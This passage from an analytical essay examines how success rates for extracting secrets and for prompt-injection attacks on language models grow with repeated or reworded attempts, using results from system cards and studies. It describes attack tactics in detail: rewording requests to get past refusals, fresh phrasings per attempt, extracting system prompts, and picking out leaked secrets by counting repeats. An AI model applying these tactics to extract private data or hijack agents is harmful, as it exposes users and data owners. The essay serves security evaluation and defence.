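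That allowance, though, depends on an assumption about how success rates are distributed near zero. A test of 100 attempts shows how many targets had no successes, but not where their rates lie between zero and a few per cent. The Beta distribution describes this range with a smooth curve that gives no target a rate of exactly zero. For the company with ninety unleakable secrets, a fitted Beta would wrongly forecast that some of them eventually leak, however many attempts went into the fit. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one method of attack, and that a different set can change the whole forecast.

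### A weaker method can overtake a stronger one

The spread of rates also affects which attack method is more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one using a specially trained attack model and the other a much cruder method that randomly changes the request. The trained model had the higher success rate with one attempt per request, but the cruder method was ahead by fifteen attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the cruder method had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the trained model on 75.2%, according to the same judge.

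For example, one method might work half the time on 20 of 100 targets and never on the others, while a second works 4% of the time on all of them. With one attempt per target, the first method extracts ten targets on average and the second extracts four. By six attempts the second method has extracted more, and by fifteen it has extracted 46 targets to the first method's 20. A defender who ranks threats by their single-attempt rates would prioritize the wrong method, at least if attackers can make more than a handful of attempts.

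### Harmful requests and secrets

The evidence for the power law and for SABER comes from harmful requests and mathematics problems. Neither study tested the extraction of secrets, where there are reasons to expect different results.

A measured success rate depends on how researchers recognise a success. A HarmBench attempt counts as a success when an automatic judge classifies the model's response as compliant, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly passed one refusal in a thousand, a request that the model always refused would still have a 63% chance of being counted as a success at least once in 1,000 attempts. For the crude method against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Researchers who plant a secret can compare the model's answer with the secret, which removes most of this problem.

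The shape of the spread may also differ, as a rough check against the Enron email results for Pythia 2.8B suggests. In those results, 1.3% of emails had a per-attempt success rate of at least 4%, and 4.4% had a rate of at least one in 217,000. Top-k sampling made 91% of the emails impossible to extract. Among the rest, the shares are about 14% and 49%, compared with about half and almost 99% of targets in the Beta example. Memorized emails therefore include far more with very low success rates than that Beta curve allows for.

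Success rates thus vary between targets at least as much for memorized text as for harmful requests, so an average is misleading here too, although the particular curve for harmful requests does not apply. A developer that can compute each passage's rate would do better to publish the spread of rates, as the *PrivacyGuard* audit partly did, than an average.

### What a clean test can rule out

Someone who can only send requests to a finished product has to test it by trying to extract data. If they see no leak, how much that proves depends on how many attempts they made.

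If each attempt has probability p of extracting a secret, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. So 100 straight failures rule out extraction rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. For any reasonably long test in which every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the corresponding limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

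A 3% success rate per attempt would be a serious weakness, and a test of 100 attempts can easily miss rates somewhat below that. If a secret has a 0.7% rate, 100 attempts will fail to extract it about half the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will extract it 99.9% of the time.

By the same rule, a tester needs around 30,000 attempts that all fail to show by testing alone that a secret meets the 0.01% limit, which keeps an attacker with 100 attempts to a 1% chance. In general, showing that an attacker has at most a 1% chance takes about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker would make. Few testers will make that many attempts at one secret, let alone at each of thousands.

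Pooling results across many secrets lowers the upper limit on the average leak rate, but not the limit for any single secret. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 100 secrets and nothing leaks. By the rule of three, those 10,000 attempts put an upper limit of 0.03% on the average rate. But the average would also be 0.03% if one secret had a leak rate of 3% and the other ninety-nine had a rate of zero. The upper limit for each secret, based on its own 100 attempts, is still 3%.

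### Developers' figures for prompt injection

The largest public record of success rates by number of attempts comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while doing a task. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. Some of these attacks aim to steal private data, while others aim to destroy data, break into systems or make payments. The figures therefore measure how often attackers hijack an agent, not how often they extract data, but they are useful for seeing what happens when someone applies a single average to many targets.

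Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests to attack AI models, builds one of the main benchmarks with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. Anthropic used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card reports a developer's test results for a new model.) The benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks by September, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1. The table also includes Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from an older Gray Swan benchmark.

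| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Reported | Predicted from a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Sept 2026) | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
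| Claude Opus 5 (Sept 2026) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Sept 2026) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The prediction is too high in every row, and the error is largest where there are many attempts and the success rate is fairly high. Some of the variation in success rate is probably between attack texts rather than between scenarios, since the benchmark contains many attacks of unequal strength. A Beta distribution predicts better than a uniform rate, but its predictions can still be too high. One that matches the first two figures for Opus 4.5 predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, compared with the reported 63%. This gap would fit a group of cases that resist nearly every attack, which a smooth curve fitted to the early attempts cannot reveal.

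The gaps at the bottom of the table deserve less weight because Anthropic rounds to one decimal place. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which puts the uniform prediction for Opus 5 in July between 2.2% and 3.7%. The reported 2.0% is slightly below that range. For Fable 5.1, rounding may explain the entire gap. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%, and a uniform rate of 0.07% predicts the reported 1.0% at fifteen attempts. Five successes are also too few to reveal much variation.

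Opus 5 appears in both cards, with an attack success rate of 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. The benchmark had changed in between, with new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks. Gray Swan had also begun testing with Anthropic's general safety classifiers on. These pass some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that using them did not worsen the results on this benchmark. A success rate depends on both the model and the set of targets, so figures for different models shouldn't be compared across the two cards. Within the September set, Fable 5.1 did best, and the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% attack success rate at fifteen attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

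### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

For each test in a second set, Anthropic published both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did, which makes the unevenness easier to see. Most of these tests used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser tests used ten attempts per scenario and attacks prepared by professional testers. All the figures below are for models that reason before answering and have no special protection against prompt injection.

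| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected from a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, computer use (July) | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8, coding (July) | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Mythos 5, browser (July) | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 125 |
| Fable 5.1, browser (September) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |

The first row is nearly the same as the example with 100 secrets. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. That scenario had a success rate of about 7.5%, and no attempts succeeded in the other thirteen. The average success rate of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios.

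The two measures can also rank models or settings differently. In the July computer-use tests, 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded when it reasoned first and 6.21% when it didn't. But the attacker succeeded at least once in seven of the fourteen scenarios with reasoning and in nine without it. Fourteen scenarios are too few to show which setting is safer, though the published averages alone would suggest that the model is safer without reasoning.

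In tests of an earlier model, some targets withstood far more attempts than the average success rate would suggest. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, as it worked through a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

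Safeguards can greatly reduce the average success rate while a persistent attacker still succeeds in every scenario. In September, Anthropic also reported results for a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on the same scenarios used in the coding test. It succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against Opus 5. Adding probes, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions, cut that to 18.2%, but Shade broke all 40 scenarios both with and without them. A scenario needs a success rate below about 0.35% to have at least an even chance of surviving 200 attempts, and a large cut from a very high starting rate doesn't bring it that low. Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive towards the attacker, since real attackers don't usually get to practise on the exact system they will attack.

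An average can also mix results from different models. When Anthropic's classifiers judge a request to be risky, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the original version of Shade, this happened to 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1's published success rate was 9.26%, but none of the 369 requests it answered itself led to a successful attack. By the rule of three, this puts the average success rate for such requests below about 0.8%. These requests may also have been easier to handle, because the classifiers had already removed the ones that looked dangerous.

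In the best result in the September card, no browser attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios with auto mode on, a setting that combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. With no successes in 1,100 attempts, the average success rate is at most about 0.3%. But each scenario was attempted only ten times, and a scenario with a 25% success rate would produce ten failures in a row more than one time in twenty.

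## Why changing the wording matters

The per-attempt success rate for extracting a single secret can be near zero with one phrasing and high with another. An attacker cannot control how well a model has memorized the secret, but may extract it by rewording a request that would fail if repeated.

When a model samples its answers, repeating a request draws again from the same probabilities, while rewording it changes those probabilities. For the toy PIN, every repeat has the same 29% chance of producing the whole PIN. A different phrasing might raise the probability of the correct second digit from 40% to 90%, which would raise the chance for the whole PIN to 66%. It might also lead the model to refuse, which would bring the chance close to zero.

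To separate the two effects, a tester can try each phrasing many times and check whether the success rates differ by more than luck would explain. Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, did this with ordinary coding problems and security puzzles instead of secrets. For each type of task, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini attempt up to 30 versions of one problem, which experts had judged equivalent, 50 times per version. If the true success rate were 60% for every version, about two-thirds of the measured rates would fall within seven percentage points of 60%. The actual rates varied much more, and in all four experiments the probability of luck alone producing so wide a spread was below one in 2,000.

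Rewording a problem can affect a model's success rate about as much as giving it real help. On one coding problem, the average success rate was 60% without help, 68% with a one-sentence hint and 87% with a step-by-step guide. But the model did better on some wordings without help than on others with it. Dalal and colleagues suspect that the decisive choices come early in an answer, where the request's wording has the most influence, though their evidence is preliminary.

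### Repeating one phrasing or drawing a new one each time

Suppose an attacker has a set of phrasings and doesn't know which of them work. The attacker could choose one at random and repeat it n times, or choose again at random before every attempt. The two plans are identical for a single attempt, but with more than one, choosing again each time succeeds at least as often.

To see why, let p be the success rate of a phrasing and m the average of p over the whole set. The cumulative success rates are

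one phrasing repeated: 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ

fresh phrasing each time: 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With fresh choices, every attempt fails with probability 1 − m regardless of earlier results, so the simple formula applies with m as the rate. With repetition, the probability that all n attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the phrasings. The curve (1 − p)ⁿ bends upwards, and Jensen's inequality says that the average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average. Repetition therefore fails at least as often as fresh choices. The two plans fail equally often only if n is 1 or all the phrasings have the same rate. For two attempts, their failure probabilities differ by exactly the variance of p.

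An attacker who repeats the same prompt relies on one wording for every attempt. If that wording is effective, the attacker soon extracts the secret and the remaining attempts add nothing, but if it is ineffective, all the attempts fail. Choosing a new wording each time spreads the attempts across effective and ineffective wordings.

An average success rate across many secrets is misleading because repeated attempts at a well-protected secret don't benefit from another secret being easier to extract. But when an attacker chooses the wording anew for each attempt, they can try every phrasing on the same secret, so the average success rate across phrasings is the right one to use.

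For example, suppose there are ten phrasings, of which one works half the time and nine never work. The average rate is 5%.

| Attempts | One random phrasing, repeated | Fresh random phrasing each time | All phrasings in turn, in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9.75% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% | 75% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Repeating one randomly chosen phrasing succeeds at most 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a phrasing that cannot work. If the attacker instead picks a phrasing at random for each of ten attempts, they miss the working one altogether 35% of the time and sometimes use it more than once. Trying each of the ten phrasings once uses the working one exactly once, which gives a 50% chance of success.

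A failed attempt is also a reason to switch phrasings. It lowers the chance that the attacker picked the working phrasing from 10% to 5.3%. A second attempt with the same phrasing then has a 2.6% chance of success, while an attempt with any one of the other nine has a 5.3% chance.

A developer who picks one of the table's phrasings at random and tests it a thousand times will see no leak in nine cases out of ten, even though the secret is easy to extract. The rule of three gives an upper limit only for the phrasing the developer tested.

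Dalal and colleagues also argue that rewording helps with requests that hardly ever work. A success rate can't fall below zero, so rewording a request that never works can only help. They assume that the success rates of reworded versions are spread evenly within a distance w of the original's rate, and they count anything below zero as zero. If the original never works, half of the rewordings don't work either, and the average success rate across all of them is w/4. If w is 20 percentage points, this is 5%, and trying ten rewordings once each gives a 40% chance of at least one success. Rewording an easy request lowers the average chance of success on a single attempt, but over many attempts the loss is tiny because at least one success is almost certain anyway.

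This argument holds only if the chance of success varies with the wording. If a model never memorized a phone number, and the number isn't in its context, no wording has a realistic chance of producing it.

### When varying the wording loses

The comparison so far is with repeating a phrasing chosen at random. An attacker who already knows the working phrasing in the example does better to repeat it, because ten repeats succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 40% for ten fresh random choices. For any one target, fresh choices beat a known phrasing only if their average success rate is higher than that phrasing's.

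The best prompt for extracting memorized text is often the passage that came just before it in the training data, and changing that passage can make the extraction fail. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024) found that masking or removing even a few random tokens in such a passage sharply reduced extraction from Pythia models. Adding random text before the passage reduced extraction less.

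Memorization probably affected the coding results too. Dalal and colleagues compared repeating the original wording with using a new rewording each time, on 60 difficult problems from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. With one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 29.8% of the problems in their original wording and 26.5% when reworded. The two were about level at five attempts, and rewording was slightly ahead at ten, by 44.6% to 44.1%. Rewording can catch up because it helps most on problems the model rarely solves in their original wording, which are the ones still unsolved after several attempts.

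To remove the advantage of familiar wording, the researchers replaced each original with the reworded version that had the middle success rate. Repetition and rewording were then about equal at one attempt (26.2% and 26.5%), but at twenty attempts rewording led by 48.2% to 42.7%. Part of this lead may come from how they calculated it. They put estimated success rates into the formula instead of running the twenty attempts, and the rate for each replacement came from only 20 answers. A wording with a true rate of 5% produces no successes in 20 answers 36% of the time, and the formula then gives it no chance of success, however many attempts are made. The estimates for the rewordings pooled many more answers. In the comparison on the original problems, where both methods had 150 answers, the lead at twenty attempts was only half a percentage point.

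Deliberately varying the attempts doesn't always help. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) tested showing the model its earlier answers to encourage a different one. Compared with independent attempts, this method produced more useful answers in a search for evidence, fewer in software repair and most of the medical diagnosis tests, and about the same number in bug finding. Jensen's inequality doesn't cover this method, because each attempt depends on the ones before it and the average quality of an answer can fall.

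### When identical requests draw identical answers

A service can make its answers repeatable, for instance by using greedy decoding or by storing its first answer to each request and reusing it. Repeating a request then doesn't help an attacker, because each phrasing either always succeeds or always fails.

A reworded request has its own fixed answer, though, and that answer may contain the secret. If one phrasing in ten produces the secret, an attacker who tries all ten is certain to get it. With sampling, the attacker in the earlier example had only a 50% chance after trying each phrasing once. Fixing the answers makes the 50% phrasing either always work or never work, so it could make the leak more reliable.

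A model may answer the same prompt differently even with the temperature set to zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, list two other sources of variation: rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way a server handles many requests at once. Ahmed and colleagues saw such variation when they asked GPT-4.1 to continue books at temperature zero. It refused some requests but later complied with identical ones, often after several more refusals. An outsider can't tell whether the model or another part of the service caused the change. Either way, one refusal from a commercial service doesn't show that the same request will fail next time.

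### Rewordings that fail together

Rewording a prompt helps more when the new versions differ more from each other. A model may respond in almost the same way to a hundred slight variations of one sentence, so if one fails, the others probably will too.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with a new phrasing. Each phrasing has a 10% chance of being one that works half the time, and the others never work. The average success rate is 5%, as before. If the phrasings are unrelated, at least one attempt succeeds 99.4% of the time. Now suppose the 100 phrasings are five groups of 20 near-copies, and each group has a 10% chance of being one where every phrasing works half the time. In the other groups, no phrasing works. The attacker then succeeds only if at least one of the five groups works, which happens about 41% of the time. Ten unrelated attempts would do about as well, so the effective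 number of attempts is about ten. Adding more near-copies to the same five groups would not raise the 41%.

Wang and colleagues found signs in programming tests that changing a prompt's wording helps when it makes the answers more varied. They had GPT-4o-mini generate 100 solutions to each problem in a standard collection. With the same prompt every time, at least one solution was correct for 82.1% of the problems. Adding varied instructions on how to approach the problem raised this to 89.9% and made the solutions less alike. Adding lines of nonsense verse did not make the solutions more varied, and at least one was correct for 81.6% of the problems.

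In tests that added text to programming problems, ideas for solving the problem helped most. Unrelated ideas and exact repeats of the question did not help, and performance fell as the additions came too close to the original wording. New ideas can help with programming because a problem has many possible solutions. The best kind of variation may be different for extracting a memorized phone number, which has only one correct form.

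Their mathematical result is more general. If success rates vary between prompts and no prompt is much worse than the original, varied prompts leave no more problems permanently unsolved than a fixed prompt does, and the unsolved share approaches its limit faster. In the ten-phrasing example, the permanently unsolved share is 90% with one randomly chosen phrasing and zero with all ten.

### Rewording and memorized text in open models

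More and colleagues measured the effect on training data directly. They ran the usual test on Pythia 6.9B, giving it 50 tokens from each of 100,000 sequences in its training text and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They then varied the prompt and counted a passage as extracted if any version worked. Their definition allows one answer for each combination of prompt and model, so the gains come from changing the prompt or the model, not from sampling again.

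Minor changes to the prompt increased the amount of text extracted by over 20%. Longer openings worked better on average, but some passages could be extracted only with a shorter one, so the longest opening, at 500 tokens, extracted less than all the lengths combined. An attacker who has the longest opening can shorten it to make the others, without knowing any more of the text.

The gain of around 20% also suggests that the different prompts mostly extracted the same passages. If their successes were rare and unrelated, several prompts would extract several times as much as one. More and colleagues didn't compare rewording with an equal number of sampled repeats, so their figure doesn't show which is the better use of an attacker's attempts.

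Using another version of a model has a similar effect to rewording the prompt, because it also changes the probabilities. Developers often release a model in several sizes and update it over time. More and colleagues imitated these updates with copies of Pythia saved at different points in its training. Together, the copies yielded about 1.5 times as much as the best single copy, since some passages that came out of an earlier copy no longer came out of a later one. Combining different kinds of variation, such as changes in prompt, model size and saved copy, up to doubled the amount extracted. Tests on OLMo, another open model, showed the same pattern.

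The effect was just as clear for personal information. More and colleagues picked 2,000 personal details from the training data and gave the models the text leading up to each. The best single model produced 22.2% of the details correctly. With several model sizes, at least one produced the correct detail in 31.0% of cases, and with several saved copies, at least one did in 33.1%.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduced extraction but not the advantage of combining attacks. The combined attack on models trained without duplicates recovered about as much as the best single attack on the ordinary models. Many passages still could not be extracted with any of the prompts, and More and colleagues cite studies in which even prompts optimized for extraction could not recover text that a model had not memorized.

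Pythia and OLMo are older open models that continue whatever text they receive. They weren't trained to refuse requests, so experiments on them can't show how wording affects refusals.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

The study by Ahmed and colleagues fills part of that gap. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models with safeguards against reproducing protected text. They counted an attempt to start a book as successful if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the text they expected next. When a model didn't comply, they automatically reworded the instruction and tried again, up to 10,000 times.

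The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Attempts up to first success | Later requests to continue | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 171 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 52 | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% |

(The detailed results at the end of the paper give slightly lower shares: 74.0%, 69.0%, 92.3% and 3.9%.)

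Only the first column of numbers counts repeated attempts. The share recovered depends mostly on how long the model continued accurately once it had started, not on how many attempts it took to start.

Harry Potter was among the most extractable books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. Extraction of one novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step on all four models.

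For the two models that needed rewording, successes took between 5 and 9,949 attempts, and GPT-4.1 also failed on *The Da Vinci Code* and *Catch-22*. A single run is a poor estimate of a model's success rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the other model's first success on Harry Potter, at attempt 258, would be compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.4%, and GPT-4.1's, at attempt 5,179, with any rate from about 0.0005% to 0.07%. These ranges overlap, so the Harry Potter result alone doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 was harder to attack. The other books are stronger evidence. On ten of the twelve books that at least one of the two models began to reproduce, GPT-4.1 either needed more attempts or failed. Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models because they used different settings for each.

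The attempt counts also repeat across books in a way that luck in sampling is unlikely to produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on exactly the sixth attempt for six books and on exactly the 23rd for three others. The rewordings came from a program that could replay the same sequence, so the same phrasings probably worked on several books. If so, the results for different books aren't independent, and an attacker who has found a phrasing that works on one book may need very few attempts on the next, and would do worse by varying the wording.

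As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models got past the first step. This is evidence against the idea that thousands of attempts will eventually match any opening by chance. But by the rule of three, 10,000 failures on one passage only rule out a chance rate above 0.03%, so they don't rule out a rate of about 0.02%, or one success in 5,179 attempts. The stronger evidence that GPT-4.1 had memorized Harry Potter is that, after its first success, it produced around 3,200 words of the book nearly word for word, including a stretch of 821 words.

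The 4% figure for GPT-4.1 also underestimates how much the model had memorized. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried requests that GPT-4.1 had refused. They recovered more text, but they made both changes at once and gave the model more of the book to work from. In an informal trial, they also extracted four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they couldn't do reliably through the API.

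### Later models and a disputed result

Newer models have replaced all four that Ahmed and colleagues tested. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, though the method still worked on some of the four systems on 9 December. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on the newer models. The study shows that rewording could defeat the safeguards of some leading products in 2025, but its attempt counts can't be applied to current ones.

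The closest later work, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), changed the models instead of the wording. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then gave the models plot summaries of excerpts from books left out of that training. They sampled 100 answers per excerpt and reported that a model could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. It counts any match of five or more consecutive words, while the usual minimum is about 37. The summaries could also give away some of the wording, although the researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt before counting. Cooper, who also worked on the thirteen-book study, accepts that the longest copied passages, some hundreds of words long, are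 genuine.

Repeated attempts make a loose standard of success much more misleading. The measure pools the matches from all 100 answers per excerpt. Together, those answers contain about 100 times as much text as the book. If a common five-word phrase had a 1% chance of appearing in each answer by coincidence, it would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. Cooper points out that the paper has no control, such as a book the models had never seen, to show how much of the total comes from coincidence.

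## How an attacker can tell which answer is the secret

The cumulative success rate counts an attack as successful if the target appears in any of the n answers. Researchers can check this because they already know the secret, but an attacker has only the answers. Many of these are false, since a model that cannot retrieve a phone number will often invent a plausible one. More attempts raise the chance that the real number is among the answers, but they also add false ones.

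Even with few options, producing the right answer can be much easier than picking it out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer, but the models' most common answer was right for only 84.3%.

How easily an attacker can tell which answer is the secret depends on the kind of secret. An attacker can test a password or a card number by trying to use it. A system prompt usually can't be tested, but if several answers agree, they may all be copies of the same text. For a detail from someone's private notes, the attacker may have neither a test nor matching answers, and so no way to choose among the candidates. Hayes and colleagues, who defined (n, p)-discoverable extraction, compare the n answers to an anonymity set, a group of records in which the real one can't be told apart from the others.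 The list can still narrow the search. If a thousand candidates for a nine-digit number include the correct one, they rule out almost all of the billion possibilities.

### Counting repeats

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 times to extract a 16-digit card number from a model, and the model outputs the true number five times and false numbers the other 995 times. If the false numbers are all different, the true number is the only one that appears more than once, so the attacker can identify it without any other information. But if one false number appears 50 times, an attacker who picks the most common answer will be wrong.

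More attempts don't help an attacker who counts answers if the model gives a wrong number more often than the true one. If the true number has a rate of 0.5% and the wrong one has 5%, their expected counts after 10,000 attempts are 50 and 500. Extra attempts help only when the true number is the model's most likely answer and the counts are still too small to show it. For example, if the true number has a rate of 0.5% and its only serious rival has 0.3%, the true number is ahead about 70% of the time after 1,000 attempts and about 98% of the time after 10,000.

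Even when no false answer repeats, the attacker has to see the secret twice to recognise it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the secret, the attacker needs 168 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it twice, compared with 69 for seeing it once. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs 473 attempts instead of 299.

Short secrets are harder to pick out because wrong answers are more likely to match each other by chance. Among 995 random four-digit PINs, one or two will typically appear at least three times, so an attacker could not identify the real PIN from three appearances. Five appearances would be enough, since the chance of any random PIN appearing that often is below 0.1%.

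### Why false answers repeat

Current models tend to repeat certain answers when they make things up. In *Vibe Password Generation*, researchers at the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a new password 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. They got only 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times. The model had no secret to leak, but an attacker who counted repeats could easily have taken that password for a real one. At the highest temperature the service allows, the same password still came up twice in ten tries. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also followed strong patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found that models often give predictable answers when asked for random numbers, which is directly relevant to PINs.

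Reasoning before answering may make wrong answers repeat more. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a standard mathematics test, it rose from 38% to 51%. The models were also wrong less often when they reasoned, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that both settings got wrong at least twice. The rate was still higher with reasoning in all nine cases with enough data.

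Althoubi also describes a study by Ding (2026) of GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. When more than 80% of the model's answers to a question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi warns that the data came from students' own runs and that the figure is imprecise. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about checking mathematical solutions, finding that voting over more samples removes random mistakes but makes systematic ones more stable. None of these experiments tried to extract a secret, and a well-memorized secret may appear more often than any made-up answer.

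An auditor can identify answers that are common for reasons other than a leak by sending the same requests to a comparison model that never had the secret. If the false card number also appears about 50 times in 1,000 attempts on that model, its frequency is not evidence of a leak. Five appearances of the true number on the original model would be strong evidence of a leak if it never appeared on the comparison model.

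### Limits on testing candidates

If an attacker can test as many candidates as they like, the secret has to appear only once, and the cumulative success rate is also the chance that they learn it. Most services don't allow unlimited password guesses. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logins, require services that follow them to limit failed attempts. The software vendor Optro gives the cap as 100 failures in a row and reports that most organisations set it far lower.

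An attacker with few guesses will try the most common candidates first. The table shows the chance of success after 1,000 attempts on the model, by the number of guesses the service allows before it locks the account.

| What the 1,000 attempts produced | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value 5 times, every false value once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True value 5 times, one false value 50 times, others once | 0% | 100% | 100% |
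| True value less common than 50 false ones | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| True value once, among 1,000 different values | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |

(In the third row, the true value is the 51st most common.)

If the model gives one false answer more often than the true secret, the attacker wastes only one guess. If it gives 50 false answers more often, an attacker limited to three guesses will fail. A million more extraction attempts will not change the order if the model really is more likely to give each of those 50 values than the true one. Raising the limit from three guesses to 100 would let the attacker reach the true value. For secrets like this, a strict lockout can protect an account even if the model regularly leaks its password.

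### Agreement between extracted system prompts

System prompts are long, so two answers are unlikely to match closely unless they have a common source. Zhang and colleagues used this to build a test that needs no outside check. They sent each model 105 phrasings of a request for its prompt, five written by hand and 100 paraphrased by GPT-4, except that they sent GPT-4 itself only the 15 most effective to save money. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions of prompts they already knew. For each candidate, the classifier uses the other answers about the same prompt to estimate how much of the secret the candidate contains. The order of those answers can affect the estimate, so the researchers averaged over different orders. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest average estimate and treats that estimate as a measure of confidence.

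Among guesses that scored above 90%, the share that were correct (the precision) was above 90% for most models and 80% for Alpaca-7B. A guess counted as correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

Part of that precision comes from how easy the targets were. Depending on the model, the best guess was right for 68% to 95% of prompts even before doubtful guesses were discarded. Suppose a hypothetical classifier accepts 90% of right guesses and 20% of wrong ones. If 86% of guesses are right, as they were for GPT-4, about 97% of those it accepts are right. If only 10% of guesses are right, the figure falls to 33%. A method that worked on the models of 2023 could therefore accept mostly wrong guesses on a model that rarely leaks.

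Answers can also agree with each other and still differ from the known prompt. When Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages, the results matched each other, but all of them lacked three sentences of the published version and had one extra. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt. The model could also have left out the same sentences every time, and an attacker can't tell which explanation is right from the agreement alone.

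*Just Ask* applied the same idea to 41 commercial models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with up to 20 attempts each. Its score measures how similar in meaning the answers are, both when the same approach is repeated and when the approach changes, and doesn't use a trained classifier. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction, and the attack reached that threshold on all 41 models. In tests with known prompts, the score correlated at 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published.

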